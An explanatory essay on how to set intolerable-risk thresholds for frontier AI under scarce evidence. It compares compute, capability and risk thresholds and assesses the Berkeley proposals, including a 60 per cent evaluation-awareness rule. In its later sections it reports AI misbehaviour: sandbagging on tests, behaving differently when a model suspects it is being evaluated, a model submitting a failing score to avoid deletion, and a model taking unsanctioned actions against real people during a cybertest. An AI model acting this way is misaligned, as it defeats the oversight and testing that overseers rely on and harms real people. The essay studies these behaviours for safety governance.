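# Setting intolerable-risk thresholds for AI under scarce evidence

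## What an intolerable-risk threshold is and what is asked of it

An intolerable-risk threshold is a line, fixed in advance, past which the risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model is unacceptable unless its developer adequately reduces it. The term goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, an intergovernmental meeting co-chaired by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed there to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they had chosen them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. The pledge is voluntary and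 covers only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union took up the same task more cautiously. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they referred to "severe" risk, never to intolerable risk, and stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They said a model could pose such a risk if it could give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. In Paris, the discussion was still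 about definitions and methods. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting held there, no universally accepted definition exists even for the main types of threshold.

### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people and a one-in-ten yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 both come to ten expected deaths a year. Regulators who limit fatalities usually go beyond this product and set a maximum likelihood for each level of severity, so they can treat the rarer, larger accident more strictly.

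A threshold for AI can sit at three different distances from that risk. A compute threshold is the farthest away. It is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can easily measure this number and forecast it before training begins. It also provides some information about ability, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But it does not directly measure what a model can do or what harm would follow, and it may be becoming less informative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how gains in ability increasingly come after the initial training, partly from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. A count of training operations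 does not capture these later gains. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Evaluators can test for this ability with expert-written questions or trials in which beginners attempt parts of the work. These tests don't measure how many people want to do this kind of harm, whether they can get access, or how well society has prepared its defences. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how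 likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

A risk threshold directly specifies what likelihood and severity of harm are unacceptable. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals use a given AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries set specific numbers. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

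Risk thresholds are attractive because they concern the harm itself and allow one unit, such as expected deaths, for hazards as different as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. Their weakness is that they depend on risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues call highly unreliable for AI at present. They add that a company that must stay under a threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Experts at the Paris meeting said estimates are unreliable because frontier systems are new, keep changing and serve countless purposes, and because there are few past incidents to learn from. Others there replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair point about when to start, but a young industry can adopt a threshold long before anyone can check whether a plant or a model meets it. People must also still decide how safe is safe enough,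 which, as the OECD account stresses, is a matter of values that a precise probability can hide.

The types of threshold can be used together. A risk model sets out the explicit steps from a capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. It can be used to convert a limit on harm into a limit on a model's capabilities.

### Safety frameworks and their terms

Companies set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous, where the thresholds lie and which safeguards apply once one is crossed. By December 2025 twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model, nine contain capability thresholds, and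 eight give conditions for halting development, which the Seoul commitments reserve for the extreme case. The frameworks have since grown longer, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still faults them for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

Some companies have also weakened their commitment to act when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic now separates its own plans at each threshold from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

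Many capability thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. The obvious experiment is to compare a group that has access to the model with one that doesn't. Because "without it" can mean several things, each framework needs a base case, the situation against which evaluators measure the difference. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI as its base case. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

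The choice of base case can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose beginners complete 20 per cent of a laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 35 per cent with the best model of 2023 and 45 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points against the 2021 base case and 10 against the 2023 one, so it would cross a 15-point threshold in one framework but not in the other. A fixed date for the base case prevents a long series of small gains from carrying the field far past the danger point without any model showing a large uplift. This could happen if the base case moved forward every year, because each model would then be compared only with its predecessor.

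Test results also depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing power that evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail a question when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can reason step by step, or when evaluators collect many attempts and keep the best. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that some of its evaluations before October 2024 did not use these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the models' abilities was low. Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks the ability or the test failed to draw it out.

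Finally, whether a model is tolerable can depend on its release condition, which is how the developer makes it available: to its own staff, to vetted customers, to the public through a controlled service, or as open weights, the files that let anyone run and alter the model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company policies, advises developers to try small and reversible releases before large or irreversible ones. A company can withdraw an online service but cannot recall open weights, and users may strip out their safeguards. The guide adds that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because someone could steal them.

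### Agreement and caution

The British guide was never binding policy, but it contains the two demands for judging any threshold. (It uses "risk threshold" more loosely than Koessler and colleagues do, for any assessment result that should trigger action.) One demand, the agreement requirement, is that different evaluators with the same evidence should reach the same determination, meaning a verdict on whether a model has met the threshold. To make this possible, the guide says companies should tie each threshold to "specific, testable observations".

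The UK government gave practical reasons for defining a threshold precisely. A company that knows exactly what would count as crossing it can plan its response beforehand and act at once, and outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. If the threshold is vague, the company can decide what it meant after seeing the results, with a launch pending. But evaluators who agree on whether a threshold was crossed can still be wrong about the risk. For example, ten evaluators may read a quiz score the same way, but the quiz may test textbook knowledge and miss the practical skill needed to make a weapon work.

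The other demand is caution. Developers test at intervals, and a new model may cross a threshold before the safeguards for it are ready. To prevent this, the guide suggests deliberately conservative thresholds, including lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action well before a model reaches the most worrying level. The margin of safety is the distance between the threshold and the level of real danger. Developers can choose a margin more easily than they can show that they have it. Anthropic's early policy called for a buffer against a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

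A margin also has a drawback. Evaluators can raise a false alarm by judging that a model has crossed a threshold when it hasn't, or they can miss a real crossing. With the same tests, a lower line means fewer missed crossings but more false alarms.

A threshold can be both cautious and clear if it is known where the danger begins. If it begins at a score of 80 on some test, a company can act at 60, and everyone will agree on whether a model scored 60. In practice, nobody knows where the danger begins or whether the test covers every route to it. In the same guide, the UK government acknowledged that predefined observations are unlikely to detect all the identified risks reliably enough, because the science of AI evaluation is young. It therefore allowed assessors to also consider surprising results from exploratory tests, expert forecasts and risk information from other companies.

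That advice is sensible, but following it brings the two demands into conflict. Two evaluators might review the same evidence, in which a model scored below the cutoff but did unexpectedly well on one exploratory test, and a panel of forecasters is worried. If only the score counts, the evaluators will agree, but they may both miss that the model has crossed the threshold. If the other evidence counts too, they are more likely to catch the crossing, but they must decide how much weight to give the exploratory result and the forecasters' concern, and no predefined test settles that.

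Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Treating a model as having crossed a threshold because nobody can rule it out is called precautionary classification, and it requires deciding how much doubt is enough. Even close access to the evidence may not settle that question. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had seen unpublished company data and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed a threshold that the company had not designated any model as exceeding. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that days later Anthropic declared that threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

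Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The dilemma is most acute under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on which model to use to estimate them.

There are three competing views on how to set thresholds when evidence is scarce. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call for "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with adequate margins of safety, and for erring on the side of caution while data are few. Koessler and colleagues would start with the likelihood and severity of harm that society is willing to accept, then work out which capabilities would exceed it. They would use such estimates to inform decisions, but not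 to dictate them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been crossed. It favours arguing case by case that the risk is low, and accepts that actors may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

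## The case for conservative provisional thresholds now

Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds because they think a rough threshold in force protects people better than an exact one still under study. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop and written comments, they expanded the February 2025 version to include harms that build up slowly through everyday use, such as discrimination and job losses.

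### The premises

The authors do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Some harms from frontier models would be severe and irreversible, so society has to prevent them and cannot rely on repairing the damage.
2. The evidence that would show exactly where the danger begins is scarce, and will stay scarce while developers are deciding what to build and release.
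3. A usable threshold today prevents more harm than an exact one that comes too late.
4. When nobody knows where the danger begins, a threshold that is too strict does less damage than one that is too lax.

If all four hold, developers and regulators should set thresholds now, err on the strict side and revise them as they learn more.

Irreversibility is a convincing reason to act early against an engineered pandemic or a dangerous release of open weights, since nobody can undo either. It is less convincing for some of the other harms in the Berkeley paper, whose definition of intolerable risk includes inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". A bank that finds its credit model discriminates can withdraw the model and at least partly compensate the applicants. The broad definition includes harms that people already suffer, but no single reason for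 urgency applies equally to everything it covers. The Berkeley paper partly allows for this by suggesting starting with the risks against which defences are weakest, and drawing a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences cost more and take longer than a software patch.

Existing estimates of rare disasters are too uncertain to settle much. Raman and colleagues cite a Gryphon Scientific study estimating that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. A regulator willing to accept one such pandemic every 5,000 years could not tell from this range whether laboratories were within the limit. Critics disputed even the range because it depended on so many assumptions.

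Showing that evidence will stay scarce is harder, because developers can test capabilities as often as they like, even if catastrophes remain rare. But the case for conservative thresholds depends only on the weaker claim that the decisive evidence will arrive after the decisions are made. With deceptive models it may never arrive, because a model that recognises tests makes each new test less informative. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a December 2025 meeting of 76 experts in London, where participants worried that once a system can deceive people effectively, the window for safety interventions "could quickly vanish".

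Waiting can also change the standard itself. Raman and colleagues ask whether it is already too late to set a threshold for AI-generated misinformation. They think they might have answered yes less than a decade ago, but people have since come to tolerate more because social media pervades daily life. If someone had written down a threshold earlier, people could at least see how far the standard had moved. Discussing psychological manipulation, several participants at the London meeting argued that if companies demand "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts, society may never deal with harms that appear slowly and differ from person to person.

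But a usable threshold can do harm if it is set at the wrong level. A badly chosen cutoff lets a developer whose model scores just under it present the result as proof of safety. Participants in London also objected that AI systems improve continuously, so any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary. That objection is weak on its own. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is as arbitrary as one of 48, but it falls in a range that people have reasons to choose, and drivers know when they are breaking it. Nobody has established such a range for AI.

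Setting a threshold too strictly does less harm than setting it too loosely if a needless delay is short and the harm from a wrong release is permanent. More testing can correct a false alarm, but nobody can recall a pathogen. Delay still deprives people of benefits, though. A strict threshold also protects people only while developers and regulators act on it, and they learn to disregard one that produces many false alarms.

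### The working rules

Raman and colleagues use this argument to set rules for placing a threshold. They would put it where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". For CBRN weapons, they call the increase severe if a model lets non-experts reach the level of human experts, and substantial at roughly a 25-point gain in measures such as the accuracy of an attack plan. When test results compare people with experts, they suggest a threshold halfway between the two, and they think this margin is especially prudent for open-weight models.

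Suppose untrained people score 20 out of 100 on a set of planning tasks and experts score 80. A model that raises untrained people to 50, the halfway point, crosses the threshold. The authors also require a gain of at least 10 points, so if untrained people already score 70, a model that raises them only to the new halfway point of 75 does not cross it. Evaluators can apply this rule easily once they have run the study, but the authors don't show that half of an expert's skill brings half the danger. The danger may begin close to expert level if an attack fails until its last step works, or much earlier if a capable group lacks only one small piece of knowledge.

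The authors define "substantial" as "something greater than detectable" and warn against calling every detectable effect intolerable. If any measurable gain counted, developers would benefit from running insensitive tests. Small gains should instead prompt closer testing and more work on safeguards. This gives developers a sensible incentive, but it leaves a wide range between detectable and severe effects. Where the authors give no number, evaluators have to decide where in that range "substantial" begins.

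They also say some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards. Users can get around nearly all present safeguards with cleverly worded requests, or remove them by fine-tuning (training the model further). This rule is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which adequate mitigation can make a severe risk tolerable. It is sound for models with open weights but more debatable for an online service, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. The argument is limited to present safeguards, so better ones could justify changing the rule.

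Raman and colleagues would not let a developer use other risky models as the only base case, because the base case would then rise with each release, and open weights would make the rise permanent. They would also compare a model with web searches, specialist textbooks and other technical documents. They reject the argument that a danger is acceptable because another product already poses it.

Finally, they want evaluators to combine several kinds of evidence. Cheap question sets can pick out models that need attention. Experts can then red-team those models, spending longer trying to get dangerous help from them. Trials with human participants, severity scales and consultation with affected communities can add what these tests miss. Evaluators should also test models working together. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), an article by the same five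 authors, cites a study in which a team of AI agents achieved a 4.3-fold improvement over single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities. The authors offer no rule for weighing these kinds of evidence when they conflict.

### Eight categories of risk

The resulting proposals cover eight categories. Raman and colleagues describe them as a template that developers and regulators should complete with explicit risk tolerances and likelihoods. The table summarizes each proposal and shows how far an evaluator could measure it as written.

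| Category | A model crosses the threshold if | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | it is "substantially more useful" for an attack than the web, scientific literature or manuals | Partly: a case study adds numbers |
| Cyber operations | it helps create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, outpaces defences or exposes new kinds of target | No: "sufficient" expertise, "significantly" changed threats |
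| Model autonomy | it can copy itself or its weights elsewhere, do critical steps of AI improvement, serve lethal autonomous weapons or "substantially" speed up sensitive research | Partly: testers can check for self-copying, but an example on research speed has y% and z% |
| Persuasion and manipulation | it makes fraud outpace existing techniques, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm | No: "severe"; an example has x% and y% |
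| Deception | it can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators | Partly: a preliminary 60% rule stands in for it |
| Toxicity | it produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence or rights violations | Partly: testers can check compliance, but "strongly linked" is open |
| Discrimination | it exceeds acceptable industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes | Partly: a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups usually indicates little disparity, but "acceptable" is open |
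| Socioeconomic disruption | it can displace a "substantial" number of jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups impoverished | No |

The numbers appear mainly where a test already exists. In the other categories, two evaluators could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree on whether a change was significant or a harm was severe.

Several thresholds also apply only after harm has occurred. Evaluators can't establish before release that a model's output has strong links to mass violence, or that it has impoverished a large population. This conflicts with the authors' main reason for having thresholds, which is to prevent intolerable harm. For slow social harms, a threshold might have to be based on something observable earlier, such as how fast employers are replacing a type of worker.

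### The 60 per cent rule

Raman and colleagues try most openly to turn a qualitative threshold into a numerical one in the category of deception. They are highly confident that developers should not let a model become able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently. They fear, for example, that a model could recognise a test of weapons knowledge, deliberately do badly on it and then help a terrorist after its release. This behaviour, called sandbagging, would undermine every other threshold that depends on testing.

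Researchers cannot yet detect this kind of deception reliably. They can read a model's written reasoning, but a more capable model might realise this and leave out anything incriminating. They can also look for mismatches between a model's internal states and what it says, but those methods are at an early stage. The paper therefore measures whether a model can tell when it is being tested, an ability that selective deception requires.

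Under the rule, evaluators should treat a model as an intolerable risk if it can correctly tell evaluation from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned with the goals its developers intend. A model with no awareness of its surroundings should be right at most half the time. At 60 per cent, the authors argue, a model has a "non-negligible" ability to mislead evaluators, including on tests of this ability. They want developers to measure often during training how well a model makes the distinction and, once it reaches 60 per cent, to stop scaling it up and be suspicious of its other test results.

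The authors call the number preliminary, express lower confidence in it and advise regulators to rely mainly on the qualitative threshold. They also explain that the rule could fail because it assumes a model does its best on recognition tests until it becomes aware enough to deceive. A model could instead answer at random throughout training, score about 50 per cent each time and become highly aware without evaluators noticing.

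The meaning of 60 per cent also depends on the mixture of items in the test. Let *s* be the share of tests that a model correctly labels as tests, and *r* the share of real uses that it correctly labels as real. If the two kinds of item are equally common, the model's accuracy is (*s* + *r*) / 2. A model that always answers "test" has an *s* of 100 per cent and an *r* of zero. It can't tell tests from real uses, yet its accuracy rises from 50 per cent on a balanced set to 80 per cent when four-fifths of the items are tests. The comparison with chance therefore works only if the evaluator balances the items or reports *s* and *r* separately.

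### Recognition and suspicion in later models

Some models have probably crossed this line since. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. If 80 per cent is its overall accuracy, it was far over the 60 per cent line. If it is only the share of tests recognised, *s*, the model still reached the line provided that *r* was at least 40 per cent, meaning that it mistook no more than six in ten real uses for tests.

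A model's statements about being tested are a poor substitute for this measurement. While recognition rose from 72 to 80 per cent, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent, so counting only disclosures would have suggested that awareness was fading. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found less unprompted awareness of evaluation in a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could mean that the Opus model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

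In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. The technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

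The 96 per cent and the 60 per cent measure different things. The 96 per cent is how often the model suspects a test during tests. To calculate its accuracy, an evaluator would also need to know how often it suspects a test in real use. Suppose we count each suspicion as the answer "test" and give tests and real tasks equal weight. If the model also suspects a test in 96 per cent of real tasks, its accuracy is (96 + 4) / 2, or 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. If it does so in only 20 per cent of real tasks, its accuracy is 88 per cent. An evaluator can't determine which is true from test results alone. Counting each suspicion as the answer "test" may also be wrong, because a model may consider that it is in a test and decide that it isn't.

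A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can be badly wrong, as an incident at the institute in July 2026 showed. Testers asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Mistaking real people for simulated ones is dangerous, but under the 60 per cent rule it would count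 in the model's favour, because each such mistake lowers *r* and therefore the model's score.

The rule also assumes that recognition is a warning of deception, but the evidence for this is mixed. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a UK AISI report from December 2025, says that models could underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they had tried to do so spontaneously. IAPS describes a contrary case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. This single staged case shows that a model can behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often models do.

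By late 2026 there was more direct evidence that awareness affects what models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript. A judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would pose much less of a problem, even if it were very good at recognising tests.

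This gap already makes test results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

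### When models pass the line and development continues

If Opus 4.6 did cross the 60 per cent line, Anthropic still went on to produce Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Any line with a margin of safety can be expected to be passed without immediate catastrophe, so critics of early thresholds could not conclude from the lack of one that this line was too strict. It is also hard for defenders to argue that the line was right and developers ignored it, because the paper that proposed it advised regulators not to rely on the number.

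The warning in the rule has held up well. Raman and colleagues said that many evaluations of a model past this point might become untrustworthy, and the disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI is an example. The later evidence gives much less support to the response the rule demands, which is to stop scaling. Developers could also respond by giving less weight to good behaviour in tests, or by working on tests that models cannot distinguish from real use.

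A provisional threshold that nobody enforces or revises is worse than one that fails openly, because people get used to crossing it. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be flexible enough to change as assessments improve. They say less about who may change a threshold, on what evidence, and which rule applies in the meantime. These details matter because the pressure to loosen a threshold is greatest when a company has just finished a model that crosses it.

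In June 2025, Newman and colleagues thought companies were approaching their own thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse. Newman and colleagues welcomed the safeguards both companies adopted in response to the warning signs, but argued that plans for a model near an intolerable-risk threshold "need to include saying no". They also called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided what the threshold was, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They wanted independent bodies to help set thresholds as well as check them, and cited a survey of experts in support.

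Having no number has drawbacks too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the test results that Anthropic published with its new model, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological threats, but asked what higher result would have reached it. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce participants' submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cutoff, outsiders cannot tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the verdict. If a company passed a provisional number and carried on, everyone could see that it had done so, even though the number would not force it to stop.

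### Absolute risks without an automatic halt

Raman and colleagues are less settled on when a company should have to stop. They write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify forgoing reasonable efforts to avoid them. But they also write that some thresholds should only trigger stronger risk management, not an immediate halt to development or release.

The two statements are compatible if a model can cross a threshold without posing an intolerable risk. For example, the authors treat self-replication as a possible red line but would set the threshold several levels before it. A model just past that threshold cannot yet replicate itself, so further tests and safeguards may be enough. Similarly, a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but the authors choose a conservative threshold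 because nobody can estimate that chance reliably.

However, their wording does not keep this distinction. In both the weapons and the deception case, they say that a model past the threshold "should be regarded as presenting an intolerable risk". If such risks are absolute, developers must treat a threshold that was deliberately set low as though it marked the danger itself. Under the 60 per cent rule, for example, developers must stop scaling on the basis of a proxy in which the authors have little confidence. Developers would then have to halt models that may be harmless because of a margin of safety, without weighing the benefits lost.

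Two separate thresholds would resolve this. Crossing the lower, conservative one would trigger more tests, better safeguards and outside review, and regulators could still weigh benefits against risks. Crossing the higher one would mean refusal whatever the benefits. Google similarly pairs an early-warning alert with a full threshold, though crossing the full threshold need not mean refusal. Raman and colleagues also distinguish a "critical" level of risk from the higher, intolerable one. They suggest that if estimates are too uncertain, regulators could bar models from sensitive uses such as health care or lending before risk becomes critical.

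But the higher threshold would have to be close to the point of real danger, and the authors recommended conservative thresholds because scarce evidence makes that point hard to find. Finding it requires estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. The Berkeley group approached this problem in 2026 with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of connected events.

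## The case for deriving thresholds from expected harm

A capability threshold can be clear even if there is no reason to set it at that particular level. One example is the threshold Raman and colleagues propose, halfway between novice and expert performance. People who want to derive thresholds from expected harm instead start by deciding how much harm is too much, then estimate which capabilities would cause it. Expected harm is the average loss over a period, such as deaths or dollars per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

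Koessler and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. They recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. If risk estimates became more reliable, companies would use them more directly in these decisions.

### Deciding how much harm is too much

Once a company has written down a limit on harm, it can no longer adjust the limit to fit a finished model, though it can still adjust its estimate of the model's expected harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors, each judging only one stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any of them to skew the total. They also think a common unit of harm would reveal inconsistencies, such as a company accepting ten times as many expected deaths from one capability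 as from another.

A limit means little unless it specifies which risks it covers and over what period. US launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is nearly the same total. If an AI company divided cyber risk into ten scenarios and allowed each one the full limit, it would in effect raise the limit tenfold. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

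The increase in risk should also be measured in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. If each company includes the harm it expects from its rivals' models in the base case, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

Someone then has to weigh the harm against the benefits. Maritime regulators did this with a ratio borrowed from aviation, using company revenues to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since many of its benefits, such as basic scientific advances, may never show up as revenue.

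Under Koessler and colleagues' approach, crossing a risk threshold might only oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax given its own risk estimates, if it had good reasons to distrust those estimates. That is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it leaves companies some of the discretion that the risk threshold was meant to remove. *Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), ties responses more closely to the estimates by sorting systems into categories by expected harm and specifying in advance which safeguards apply to each.

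### What nuclear power and aviation have that AI lacks

Regulators already put such limits into numbers in aviation and nuclear power. The US aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* as one in every 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. US nuclear regulators have separate limits for people living within one mile of a plant and for the population within 50 miles, and they compared nuclear power with coal when setting them.

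Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries. None of these numbers came from calculation alone. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. So AI regulators can't look up the right number, although they could copy one, as others have.

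Checking whether a system meets the limit is much harder, because nobody can watch an aircraft for 114,000 years. Engineers instead break a disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance of all three failing together is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Test crews can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours within months.

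The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale use of this approach for a complex engineered system. The study worked backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forwards from an initial fault to its possible consequences. This method requires analysts to know the system's parts and how they fail, and to account for failures that share a cause. The design must also stay stable long enough for its record to remain relevant.

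AI meets these conditions poorly, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail or be misused, and new models change the odds quickly. Abilities tend to rise together, so a model good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it. Attackers also change tactics when defenders respond, unlike mechanical parts.

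Analysts also have no record to check the result against. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by researchers who developed a method for AI, cites the 1975 reactor study as a precedent for starting anyway. They expect imperfect first estimates that others can dispute and improve. But the reactor analysts had the advantage of studying a machine with known components.

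### From test scores to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues developed their method at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The method uses six steps to convert a model's test scores into a range of yearly damage. They have tried it most thoroughly on cyberattacks.

1. They choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are historically common, plausible and likely to change with AI.
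2. They break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the damage when it does.
3. They estimate these quantities for the base case, with little or no use of AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. They choose test scores that can stand in for real ability. A suitable test must still be hard for the best models, have the confidence of other researchers and resemble the steps of the attack.
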